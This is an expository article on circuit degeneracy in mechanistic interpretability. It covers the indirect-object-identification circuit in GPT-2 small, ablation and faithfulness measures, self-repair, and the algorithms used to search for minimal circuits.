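# Circuit Degeneracy: When Several Sub-Networks Explain the Same Behaviour, and How to Search for Minimal or Robust Ones

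## What a circuit is and how one is tested

A circuit is a small part of a trained neural network that reproduces one of the network's behaviours when researchers switch everything else off. Searching for circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does by studying its internal computations. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the research programme to Olah and colleagues, who in 2020 described networks as interpretable features joined by understandable algorithms. Others later applied the idea to language models.

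A behaviour may well have more than one circuit, although researchers often write about "the" circuit as if there were only one. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, report circuits in a single language model that perform the same task but share very few connections. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, repeated one search under the same conditions and found structurally different circuits. They call this circuit degeneracy, meaning that one trained network contains several structurally different circuits that each reproduce the same behaviour. Whether two circuits meet that definition depends a good deal on what a researcher counts as a part of the network, how they switch parts off, and how they decide that a circuit reproduces the behaviour.

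### The network as a graph

Much of this research uses GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by current standards, but it is the only model that all the main search methods support. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information from earlier token positions to later ones, and MLPs transform the information at each position.

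Heads and MLPs communicate through the residual stream, a running vector of numbers that the model keeps for each token position. Every component takes the stream as input, computes something and adds its result back. Leaving out some normalisation steps, Chen and colleagues write one layer as

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_h \Delta_h(x_i) + \Delta_{\text{mlp}}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

where $x_i$ is the stream entering layer $i$, each $\Delta_h$ is the contribution of one head, and $x_i^{\text{mid}}$ is the stream after the heads have added theirs. Since components only ever add, the stream at any depth is a plain sum with one term for the original input and one for every earlier component. A researcher can therefore treat each term arriving at a late component as a separate connection, and cut one while leaving the others alone.

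In the computational graph, the nodes are components, and an edge carries one component's output to another. A circuit is a subset of this graph. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) counts every edge in GPT-2 small. The graph has 158 nodes: 144 attention heads, 12 MLPs, the input and the output. Each head takes three inputs, the query, key and value. The query and key together determine which positions the head draws on, and the value determines what it carries over. A connection from another component to a head therefore counts as three edges. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so no edges connect them, but each has an edge to that layer's MLP.

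| Edges | How the count arises | Number |
|---|---|---|
| From a head to a head in a later layer | 66 pairs of layers × 12 × 12 heads × 3 inputs | 28,512 |
| Between a head and the input or an MLP | 432 from the input to heads, 2,376 from MLPs to later heads, 936 from heads to MLPs | 3,744 |
| Among the input and the MLPs | 12 from the input, 66 from MLP to later MLP | 78 |
| Into the output | 144 heads, 12 MLPs, the input | 157 |
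| Total | | 32,491 |

Any subset of these 32,491 edges is a candidate circuit, so there are roughly 10 to the power 9,780 candidates, and nobody can check more than a tiny fraction of them.

The total number of edges also depends on how the graph is defined. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every component a separate node at every token position, which gives the same model between 580,000 and 600,000 edges on short prompts. Other graphs use individual neurons as nodes. A circuit's size, such as 1,000 edges, therefore means little without knowing which graph the edges come from.

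### The running example: indirect object identification

The behaviour that circuit researchers have studied most is indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced it with prompts like these:

- ABBA: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- BABA: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"

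The right continuation is "Mary" both times. The letters give the order of the names, including the answer, with A for the indirect object (Mary) and B for the subject (John). The two patterns differ only in which name comes first. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 templates (fixed sentences with slots for names, places and objects) and used each in both orders.

Their main measure is the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". GPT-2 small averages 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", and it gives the right name the higher score on 99.3% of prompts.

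They explain this with 26 attention heads in seven groups. The algorithm they propose is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

- Three duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has already appeared, and where.
- Two previous token heads and four induction heads deliver much the same signal by a longer route. A previous token head marks the word after the first "John" as having followed "John", and the induction heads find that mark when the name comes up again.
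- Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry the signal to the end of the prompt, where it steers later heads away from "John".
- Three name mover heads at the end attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.
- Two negative name mover heads also attend to that name, but push its score down.
- Eight backup name mover heads take up the copying mainly when someone disables the regular name movers.

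It is odd that a circuit for getting the answer right includes the negative name movers, which lower the right answer's score. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads hedge the model's predictions, which would reduce its training loss when it is confidently wrong. Their presence makes "the circuit for IOI" ambiguous. The phrase could mean the parts that produce the right answer, which would leave these heads out, or the parts that produce the model's actual output, including its level of confidence, which would have to keep them.

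This circuit consists only of attention heads. Wang and colleagues left every MLP running when they tested the 26 heads, although they had found in early trials that the model cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are knocked out. Their result is therefore not directly comparable with a list of edges drawn from the 32,491.

### Ablation on one prompt

Head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) is one of the name movers. On the ABBA prompt, it attends from the final token to "Mary" and adds a vector to the residual stream that raises the score of "Mary". To find out how much this matters, a researcher replaces the vector, lets the rest of the model run, and sees how the prediction changes. This is called ablation, and there are several options for the replacement vector.

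Zero ablation replaces the vector with zeros. This is simple, but a head's output is rarely near zero in normal operation, and later components may depend on its average level. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

In mean ablation, the replacement is the head's average output over many prompts. The average no longer favours "Mary", but it may still carry information common to all the prompts, such as that a name comes next, so the choice of prompts matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names because every IOI prompt repeats a name, and an average over IOI prompts would have kept that information.

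Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on one other prompt. This can be any prompt from the dataset, such as one about Alice and Bob, but it is more often a corrupted prompt, a near-copy of the original that lacks the crucial information. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) change the second "John" to a third name, giving "When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave a drink to", so the model has little basis for choosing between Mary and John. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) prefer to replace a signal with its value on another input because more interpretability projects had done so. They also cite a 2022 argument by Chan and colleagues that replacing signals with zeros or averages takes the model too far from the states it can actually enter.

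Researchers test an edge the same way, except that the replacement reaches only one receiving component. To test a whole circuit, they leave the edges inside it alone and replace the signal on every edge outside it.

Li and Janson point out that a replacement deletes information, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure, but can also insert false information. If the vector comes from a prompt where the answer was "Alice", the model has lost "Mary" and gained a push towards "Alice". To estimate the second effect, they trained for each component the constant replacement that harms the model least. On IOI, for the median component, this constant did 11.1% of the damage of zero ablation, 17.7% of that of resampling from a random prompt, and 33.0% of that of mean ablation. Most of the damage measured by the common methods therefore seems to be damage of this second kind. The ranking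 of components also changes with the method. Damage under zero ablation had a rank correlation of 0.59 with damage under matched corrupted prompts, compared with about 0.83 for mean ablation. Two researchers could therefore reasonably keep different heads because they chose different ablations.

The harshest test of a circuit sets every edge outside it to zero. Chen and colleagues call a circuit that can still do the task a sheaf, or more plainly, a standalone circuit. Ordinary circuits typically fail this test because they use background information, such as sentence structure or the expectation of a name, that is computed outside the circuit. A lot of this information remains when the outside edges are instead set to averages or to values from corrupted prompts.

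### Four things to measure

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit's output matches the full model's. Hanna and colleagues use a normalised score,

$$\frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

where $m$ is the circuit's performance, $b$ the full model's on the normal prompts and $b'$ the full model's on the corrupted ones. A circuit that does no better than the corrupted model scores 0 and one that equals the full model scores 1. They look for circuits that reach at least 0.85 with 1–2% of the edges. For the 26 heads, Wang and colleagues report a logit difference 0.46 below the model's 3.56, or 87% of full performance. Scores above 1 are possible too. A circuit without the negative name movers can favour "Mary" more strongly than the model itself does, which is a failure of faithfulness even though it looks like success at the task.

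The main alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the full model's probabilities $P$ with the circuit's probabilities $Q$ over every possible next token $t$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. It can disagree sharply with the logit difference. GPT-2 small gives the right name a probability of 49% on average. Suppose a circuit gives "Mary" 7% and "John" 0.2%, with the rest spread over unrelated words. Its logit difference is nearly perfect because the ratio between the names is intact, but its KL divergence is large because it has lost most of the model's prediction. Accuracy, the share of prompts on which "Mary" beats "John", is more lenient than either measure. Calling a circuit "faithful" therefore means little without naming the metric.

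A circuit is complete if it contains everything in the model that contributes to the behaviour, including backups. A faithful circuit can easily be incomplete. If a model had two separate routes to "Mary", either one alone would pass a faithfulness test. Wang and colleagues test completeness by disabling the same heads in the circuit and in the full model and checking whether performance drops equally in both. Chen and colleagues instead delete the circuit and check whether the rest of the model can still do the task. Passing one of these tests does not guarantee passing the other.

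Minimality is whether anything can go without the behaviour going too. The weakest check removes parts one at a time; stricter ones consider combinations.

The overlap between two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them (the Jaccard index, or intersection over union). Two circuits of 1,000 edges with 500 in common have an overlap of 33%, not 50%, because the union holds 1,500 edges. Two circuits of that size drawn at random from the 32,491 edges would share about 31, an overlap of 1.6%, which is roughly the baseline for judging a low figure. Overlap does not measure quality. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits that all had high node overlap with a reference circuit and found that some were clearly more faithful than others.

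### How the search methods choose edges

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), from Conmy and colleagues, starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it replaces the value of one incoming edge at a time with that edge's value on a corrupted prompt, and removes the edge if the KL divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold. Each decision depends on which edges have already been removed, and in one of their experiments the visiting order changed the result.

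*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) turned edge attribution patching (EAP) into a search method that avoids testing edges individually. EAP estimates each edge's effect by multiplying the change in its signal between the normal and the corrupted prompt by the gradient, the rate at which the model's loss responds to small changes in that signal. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge, and the researcher keeps the edges with the highest scores. On a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation between these estimates and the measured effects (R² = 0.27), although EAP still recovered known circuits well.

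A gradient can be zero at the normal input even when a larger change would matter a lot. EAP-IG, from Hanna and colleagues, addresses this by averaging the gradient over several steps (five in their experiments) on the path between the corrupted and the normal input.

Edge Pruning and DiscoGP learn a mask, with an on–off switch for each edge. According to Chen and colleagues, both adjust all the switches together by gradient descent, using an objective that rewards agreement with the full model and penalises the number of edges left on. Edge Pruning replaces the signals on switched-off edges with averages or signals from corrupted prompts, while DiscoGP replaces them with zeros and so looks for standalone circuits. DiscoGP also uses random numbers in setting its switches during training, which is one obvious reason two runs might find different circuits.

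### Degeneracy, redundancy and two neighbouring ideas

The word "degeneracy" comes from biology. Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, define it as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. The standard example is the genetic code, in which several three-letter codons specify the same amino acid.

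In engineering, redundancy means having copies of one structure. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a paper on the immune system, gives a boat with twin engines as an example of redundancy and a boat with sails and oars as an example of degeneracy. Among the IOI heads, three name movers that all attend to "Mary" and copy it resemble the twin engines. The duplicate token heads and the induction heads are closer to sails and oars, because they signal the position of the first "John" by different routes.

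The boat analogy needs some care because circuit degeneracy, as defined above, only requires the circuits to differ in their edges. Two circuits with different edges can carry out the same computation, and Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that most of theirs do. Low overlap therefore does not show whether two circuits carry out different computations.

Circuit degeneracy is also a claim about one network with fixed weights, which separates it from two other phenomena. The first is that separately trained networks may solve the same task in different ways. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* describes a biological parallel, in which two simulated neural networks with completely different ion channel and synapse properties generate the same rhythm. The second is that many settings of the weights can give a network the same function and therefore the same loss. For example, swapping two neurons inside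 an MLP, along with their connections, changes the weights but none of the outputs. Researchers call this second phenomenon degeneracy too. Neither phenomenon shows whether a single network has several circuits for the same behaviour. If someone retrained GPT-2 small and found a different IOI circuit in the new copy, we still wouldn't know whether the original contains a second one.

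## Why one behaviour can have several sufficient circuits

### More contributions than the answer needs

A network can contain several circuits for one behaviour simply because its parts add more to the right answer than the answer requires. Suppose ten edges each add 1 to the score of the right answer, and the model gives that answer whenever the score is at least 5. The full model scores 10. Any five edges are enough, and a circuit of five is minimal because losing one more edge leaves a score of 4. The number of ways to choose five edges out of ten is

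$$\binom{10}{5} = \frac{10!}{5!\,5!} = 252$$

The five edges that a minimal circuit leaves out also score 5, so they form another minimal circuit. The 252 circuits therefore form 126 pairs in which the two circuits share no edges, so no edge belongs to all 252. Two different circuits overlap by about 35% on average.

Testing this model one edge at a time would misleadingly make every edge look unimportant, because ablating any single edge only lowers the score from 10 to 9, which doesn't change the answer. A search that goes through the edges in order and deletes each one whose removal still leaves the answer unchanged would delete edges 1 to 5 and keep edges 6 to 10. In the opposite order, it would keep edges 1 to 5 instead. Chen and colleagues saw a similar order effect when they changed the order in which ACDC visits the heads within each layer.

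How many circuits there are, and how different they can be, depends on the size of the surplus:

| Score needed | Minimal circuits | Lowest possible overlap between two of them | Can the leftover edges do the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 252 | 0% | Yes |
| 6 | 210 | 20% | No |
| 7 | 120 | 40% | No |
| 8 | 45 | 60% | No |
| 9 | 10 | 80% | No |
| 10 | 1 | – | No |

A model can have two circuits with no shared edges only if its total score is at least twice the required score. But it can have many overlapping circuits with a much smaller surplus. If the answer needs a score of 6, each minimal circuit uses six of the ten edges, and deleting it leaves four, too few to produce the answer. A researcher who checks completeness by deleting the circuit would see the behaviour disappear and might conclude that they had found the only circuit, when there are 209 others.

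Edges that lower the score make this test even less informative. If the required score is again 5 and an eleventh edge subtracts 3, much as the negative name mover heads lower the score of "Mary", the full model scores 7. Edges 1 to 5 still form a circuit, and so do edges 6 to 10. But the complement of edges 1 to 5 includes the negative edge and scores only 2, so it fails even though it contains the circuit formed by edges 6 to 10. Something similar may happen in GPT-2 small, where Chen and colleagues found IOI circuits that share very few edges but whose complements perform at about chance.

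Some edges in real models seem to be partly interchangeable, although they don't all contribute equally. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on Pythia, a family of language models, using separate sets of inputs with rarer and more common tokens. Some edges turned up for every set and others for only one. When they added the edges specific to one set to the edges common to all, accuracy on the other sets rose 81–97% as much as it did on the set the edges came from. The same number of random edges gave a boost of only 1–3%. The edges ACDC selected for one set therefore also helped on the others, as one would expect if a model has more helpful edges than any one circuit needs.

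### Components that compensate for damage

Ablation can also create a sufficient circuit out of parts that contribute little to the behaviour in the intact model. A classic example is the IOI circuit's backup name mover heads, which take over when the main name movers are ablated. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described a more general version, in which later layers compensated for an ablated attention layer. They called this the Hydra effect, though researchers now usually call it self-repair.

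Testing a circuit means ablating everything outside it, which can trigger self-repair. If the circuit contains the backup heads but not the name movers, the test ablates the name movers, and the backup heads start to help. A circuit with the name movers and a circuit with the backup heads could therefore both pass, although the intact model relies mainly on the name movers.

One of several later explanations comes from McDougall and colleagues, who found in 2023 that one head in GPT-2 small suppresses whatever token the model is currently predicting. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych, 2026) summarises this as suppression of tokens that appeared earlier in the text, which stops when the signal that triggered it is gone. Suppose such a head cancels 30% of the support for "Mary", and two other heads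 contribute 3 and 2 units of support. The final score is 70% of 5, or 3.5. Ablating the head that contributes 3 leaves 70% of 2, or 1.4. The score drops by 2.1 rather than 3, even though no component has switched on to compensate.

Rushing and Nanda (2024) attributed self-repair to two further mechanisms. One is layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before a component reads it. If an ablation removes a large vector, the stream shrinks, so the rescaling magnifies what remains. The other is a group of late MLP neurons that they call anti-erasure neurons. These counteract an earlier head's output, and do so less when that head is ablated. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

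Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, disagree. They claim that the compensating parts respond in the same way all the time, and that an ablation only reveals it. To test this, they replaced the usual on–off ablation with a graded one. They took pairs of statements, one true and one false, that were otherwise worded identically, and asked a model for a verdict on each. In each model, they located one or two neurons that carried more than half of the verdict signal. They then set those neurons to a chosen dose $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ the neurons have their normal values, at 0 they carry no information about whether the statement is true, and at −1 they have the values from the opposite statement. For a later neuron or other direction $r$, the contribution to the right verdict was close to a straight line:

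$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is what the later part contributes when the signal is absent, and $\gamma_r$ is its fixed response to the signal. Suppose $\text{own}_r = 2$ and $\gamma_r = -3$. The part contributes −1 in the intact model, which works against the right verdict, and 2 once the signal is removed. Someone who compared only the intact and ablated models would probably say that a backup had switched on, but the part follows the same rule in both. Ahmad and colleagues call a part with a negative slope a counterweight.

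They measured 81 such directions across four models from different developers, and 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between, with R² values from 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads that the intervention could reach followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. The split of 52 to 16 is weak evidence about networks in general, since they picked directions whose weights visibly promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. The linear fit also fails beyond $\lambda = -1$, where the response levels off. Because three of the ten IOI heads did not follow the rule, Rushing and Nanda's view that there are several mechanisms remains possible.

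If Ahmad and colleagues are right about most cases, the choice of ablation method affects fairly directly which circuits pass. Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling remove different amounts of the signal, so they trigger different amounts of compensation. A circuit made of compensating components could therefore pass under one method and fail under another.

Rohweder and colleagues propose that training produces compensation because of how text is structured. Separate parts of a text often give evidence about the same hidden fact, such as its topic, and they argue that different components learn to use different parts of that evidence. They also assume diminishing returns, so a second piece of evidence adds less than the first. Suppose either of two components alone gives the right token a score of 4, and both together give it 5. In the intact model, each component seems to be worth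 only 1, because removing it lowers the score from 5 to 4, but it is worth 4 when the other is missing.

They tested the idea by training two identical small models, one on sequences with a hidden variable running through the whole sequence and the other on sequences with the same surface statistics but no such variable. The Hydra effect was significantly stronger in the first model. It also appeared in a model they trained on an artificial grammar and in OLMo-1B, a language model trained on ordinary text, but not in a model trained on simple word-sequence statistics. This is decent evidence that the training data matters. Their theorem is harder to apply because it implies that ablating one component doesn't lower the right token's expected score at all, whereas self-repair in real models usually makes up only part of the loss.

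Chen and colleagues argue that their low-overlap circuits are all active while the model runs normally and are not backups.

The test doesn't show whether a circuit is active in the intact model. It runs each circuit with every other edge set to zero, which is about as drastic as ablation gets, and backups become active in response to ablation. To find out, a researcher would have to compare the signals a circuit's edges carry in the intact model with the signals they carry when the circuit runs alone.

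### An argument from counting

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that low-overlap circuits should be common, which leads up to Theorem A.4 in their appendix. It relies on the enormous number of subsets that a large collection of parts has. The same idea explains a familiar puzzle, in which any ten two-digit numbers contain two different groups with the same sum, because there are 1,023 possible groups and no sum exceeds 990.

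In the proof, the numbers are the contributions of edges. Chen and colleagues assume that each edge $e$ has a roughly fixed effect on the model's scores for the possible answers. They write these effects, for every score on every prompt, as one long list $\mathbf{s}_e$. With $N$ prompts and $m$ scores per prompt, the list has $D = N \times m$ entries. The effect of a circuit $C$ is then the sum over the edges it keeps:

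$$\mathbf{S}(C) = \sum_{e \in C} \mathbf{s}_e$$

Two circuits whose sums are nearly equal produce nearly the same scores on every prompt. To show that such pairs exist, Chen and colleagues divide the space of possible sums into cells of width $\delta$. If a circuit has $s$ edges and no edge changes any score by more than $B$, every entry of the sum lies between $-sB$ and $sB$. The number of cells is therefore at most

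$$K = \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}$$

A network with $E$ edges has $\binom{E}{s}$ possible circuits of $s$ edges. If this number is larger than the number of cells, $K$, at least two circuits must share a cell, so their sums differ by at most $\delta$ in every entry. These two circuits might still be almost identical. But if a cell holds more circuits than can overlap heavily with any given one, it must contain a pair with low overlap.

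The last ingredient is a decision margin, the lead of the top answer over the runner-up. If "Mary" leads by 3.56 and no score moves by as much as 1.78, "Mary" stays on top. Differences this small therefore don't affect accuracy, but they do affect KL divergence, which the theorem doesn't cover.

The theorem itself is weaker than this outline suggests. It has five assumptions:

- Edges simply add their contributions to the residual stream, with no normalisation.
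- Their effects on the scores are approximately linear.
- The full model has a minimum margin on every prompt.
- The scores of any circuit under consideration stay within less than half that margin of the full model's scores.
- Two low-overlap sets of edges with matching contributions exist.

The result depends mostly on the final two assumptions. If a circuit's scores stay that close to the full model's, it gives the same answers. Assuming that two matching sets exist comes close to assuming the conclusion. The counting argument is meant to show that such sets exist, but two circuits that share a cell are only guaranteed to agree with each other. Both could be wrong in the same way, which seems quite likely when most small subsets of a network produce nonsense.

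The counting argument also works for only a small number of prompts. The proof uses a coarse graph with one edge for each head and each MLP, so GPT-2 small has 12 × 13 = 156 edges and $2^{156}$ subsets of them. The formula for $K$ allows at least two cells per entry, so $K$ is at least $2^D$, and the argument guarantees nothing once $D$ reaches 156. That takes 78 prompts with two scores each, or a single prompt with scores for all 50,257 tokens in the model's vocabulary. If the range of possible sums is 100 times the tolerance $\delta$, the guarantee ends at 23 entries, or a dozen prompts with two scores each. Using the full graph of 32,491 edges would extend the guarantee to many more entries, but edges in that graph feed into one another, so treating their effects as a simple sum is harder to justify.

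Linearity is a doubtful assumption. A sparse circuit removes well over 90% of the edges, and an approximation that holds for small changes to the full model may not hold for a change of that size. Self-repair directly violates linearity, because the contribution of one part then depends on whether another is present. The theorem is best read as conditional. If a model contains different sets of edges with matching effects and a comfortable margin, comparing accuracy can't distinguish them. Evidence on whether GPT-2 small contains such sets has to come from searches rather than from the theorem.

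### Counting every circuit in a small network

Researchers can check every candidate circuit in a small enough network, so they don't have to rely on a search. Méloux and colleagues did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They trained small multilayer perceptrons on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They went through the possible circuits, kept those that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and counted the ways of reading each one as a set of logic gates.

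A hand-built network shows what such a count involves. It has two inputs, $A$ and $B$, and four hidden neurons:

| $A, B$ | $h_1 = \max(0, A+B)$ | $h_2 = \max(0, A+B-1)$ | $h_3 = \max(0, A-B)$ | $h_4 = \max(0, B-A)$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output is $\tfrac{1}{2}(h_1 - 2h_2 + h_3 + h_4)$, and an output above 0.25 counts as "true". Of the 16 subsets of the hidden neurons, six compute XOR perfectly when the other neurons are set to zero. Two of these six are minimal, $\{h_1, h_2\}$ and $\{h_3, h_4\}$.

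These two circuits share no hidden neurons, and they also use different algorithms. The pair $h_1$ and $h_2$ checks that at least one input is true and then rules out the case where both are. The pair $h_3$ and $h_4$ detects $A$ without $B$, or $B$ without $A$. If the network had instead contained two copies of $h_1$ and $h_2$, it would still have had two separate circuits, but both would have used the same algorithm.

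Even a single circuit can have more than one interpretation. In the circuit with $h_3$ and $h_4$, the output neuron could be an OR gate, which is true if either neuron is active, or an XOR gate, which is true if exactly one is. No input activates both neurons, so both gates fit the network's behaviour equally well. A researcher can also decide that a high value means "false" rather than "true" and change the gates to match. This changes the list of gates but hardly changes the explanation, so a raw count of interpretations can overstate how much room there is for real disagreement.

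For one XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 logic-gate readings each, or about 45,500 circuit-reading pairs for a function with only four possible inputs. As in the hand-built network, some of these circuits may just be smaller perfect circuits with harmless extra parts, so there may be fewer than 85 real alternatives.

The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the layers went from 2 to 5 neurons. Each additional neuron or connection doubles the number of candidate circuits, because a circuit can either keep it or drop it. Training a network on more tasks, up to four, reduced the number of explanations. This fits the idea of surplus, since a network that uses its neurons for several tasks has fewer to spare for each one. In an extension to MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, the search found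 3,209 circuits, so the problem isn't confined to logical functions.

It is hard to say what these results imply for language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so it is easy for a circuit to get them all right. A language task has far more inputs on which a candidate circuit could fail. But GPT-2 small also has far more parts than any of these networks, and the number of circuits rose sharply with width. The XOR networks also have no attention heads. Chen and colleagues point out that Méloux and colleagues use a different notion of circuit from the edge-based one used for language models. They regard the results mainly as evidence about superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them share neurons. The enumeration does prove that perfect behaviour on every possible input is not enough to identify a single circuit.

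### When there might be only one circuit

The ten-edge model has a unique circuit when the answer needs all ten edges. A real network would come close to this if it had little spare capacity, or if its task were hard enough to use up the capacity it had. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (ICLR 2026) describes experiments on both possibilities. The experiments again used small multilayer perceptrons and logical tasks, but varied the architecture and training to see when equivalent circuits appear.

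Larger hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits, in line with what Méloux and colleagues found. L1 regularisation, which penalises large weights and pushes many of them towards zero, correlated only weakly with uniqueness, as did orthogonalisation, which makes the directions that a network uses more independent of one another. Task complexity was a strong predictor of uniqueness. When the task became simpler, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway with increasingly redundant circuits. One pathway can have many circuits because a circuit is a choice of parts, and a simple pathway with surplus parts allows many choices. On this evidence, the easy and narrow tasks that researchers favour for circuit discovery are probably among the worst for finding a unique circuit.

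Someone who studies an existing model can't change its width or training, but can change what counts as a circuit. Accuracy on IOI only requires the score for "Mary" to be above the score for "John". GPT-2 small has an average lead of 3.56, so a circuit can lose much of that lead and still be accurate. Matching the model's full output is more demanding. In the ten-edge model, only the complete set of edges reproduces a score of 10. Chen and colleagues found a similar difference when they ran Edge Pruning repeatedly on IOI with two objectives. The lowest overlap between two circuits was 6.4% when the objective rewarded only the right answer, and 34% when it was the KL divergence from the full model. They suggest that the KL objective keeps edges that preserve the model's overall output but have little to do with the task, so part of the overlap may not reflect how the model performs IOI.

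Even a circuit that matches the full model's score exactly may not be unique, because contributions can cancel. Suppose a model has twelve edges that each add 1 and one edge that subtracts 2. Its score is 10, and any ten of the positive edges reproduce it, so there are 66 minimal circuits. Cancellation is a realistic concern in GPT-2 small, which has negative name movers and counterweights.

Researchers can also test whether a circuit behaves like the model when they change the inputs or intervene on its parts. According to *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, an essay on choosing between candidate circuits, counterfactual tests narrowed the candidates more than observation or intervention alone, but did not determine which edges belong to the circuit. The essay suggests that researchers may have to study the weights as well as the activations. Whether they need a unique circuit depends on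 what they want to use it for.

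## Searching for a minimal circuit

Researchers usually want a circuit with no unnecessary parts, even if they accept that a behaviour has several circuits, because a smaller circuit is easier to understand. "Minimal" has at least four meanings. A researcher can find a circuit that meets the weakest definition with a handful of tests, but finding one that meets the strongest is infeasible for most networks.

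### Four versions of minimality

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define all four versions relative to a yes-or-no test of faithfulness, such as whether the KL divergence from the full model stays below a threshold. From strongest to weakest, a circuit that passes the test is:

- **smallest possible** (they call it cardinally minimal) if no circuit with fewer parts passes
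- **subset-minimal** if it fails whenever someone removes one or more of its parts, in any combination
- **locally minimal** if it fails whenever someone removes exactly one part, whichever part that is
- **quasi-minimal** if it has at least one part whose removal makes it fail.

They illustrate the definitions with a network of six components and two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are each 0 or 1. Component $v_1$ outputs $x_2$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ both output $x_1$, $v_4$ and $v_5$ both output $x_1$ XOR $x_2$, and $v_6$ always outputs 0. The network combines all six by XOR. Identical signals cancel in pairs, so the result is $x_2$. If a circuit passes only when it gives $x_2$ for every input, 16 of the 64 possible subsets pass:

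| Version | Example | Why it isn't minimal in the next stronger sense | Number of circuits that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible | $\{v_1\}$ | – | 1 |
| Subset-minimal | $\{v_2, v_4\}$ | $\{v_1\}$ has fewer parts | 5 |
| Locally minimal | $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ | Removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves $v_1$, which passes | 8 |
| Quasi-minimal | All six components | Removing $v_6$ changes nothing | 16 |

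Hadad and colleagues give $v_1$ to $v_5$ as their example of a quasi-minimal circuit, but it is also locally minimal, because removing any one of the five changes the output.

All 16 passing circuits in this network are quasi-minimal, so the criterion excludes none of them. It does exclude the full model in the earlier ten-edge example when the answer needs a score of 5, because removing any single edge makes no difference.

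The network has only one smallest circuit, $\{v_1\}$, but $\{v_2, v_4\}$ and $\{v_3, v_5\}$ also produce $x_2$, and the three circuits share no parts. The smallest circuit reads $x_2$ directly, while the other two recover it by combining $x_1$ with $x_1$ XOR $x_2$, a method that a search for only the smallest circuit would miss.

### Greedy searches and their costs

Hadad and colleagues analyse three greedy algorithms, which start from the full network and never restore a part once its deletion is accepted. Running time depends mainly on the number of faithfulness checks, because each check runs the candidate circuit on all the prompts.

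1. **Binary search.** The researcher puts the parts in some order and removes the first half. If the rest passes, the next attempt removes more parts, and if it fails, fewer, with the range halving each time. Suppose there are eight parts. Removing the first four works, removing the first six fails, and removing the first five works. The search returns parts 6, 7 and 8. Part 6 is a breaking point, but nobody has checked whether the circuit needs parts 7 and 8.
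2. **Single pass.** The researcher visits every part once and deletes it if the remaining circuit still passes.
3. **Repeated passes.** The researcher repeats the single pass until a whole pass deletes nothing.

| Search | What it guarantees | Checks for $n$ parts | Checks for the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | A quasi-minimal circuit | About $\log_2 n$ | 15 |
| Single pass | A quasi-minimal circuit at some point during the search | $n$ | 32,491 |
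| Repeated passes | A locally minimal circuit | At most $n(n+1)/2$ | At most about 528 million |

The binary search comes from *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025). Repeated passes reach their worst case only if each pass deletes a single edge. A search that deletes most edges in its first pass would probably need far fewer checks.

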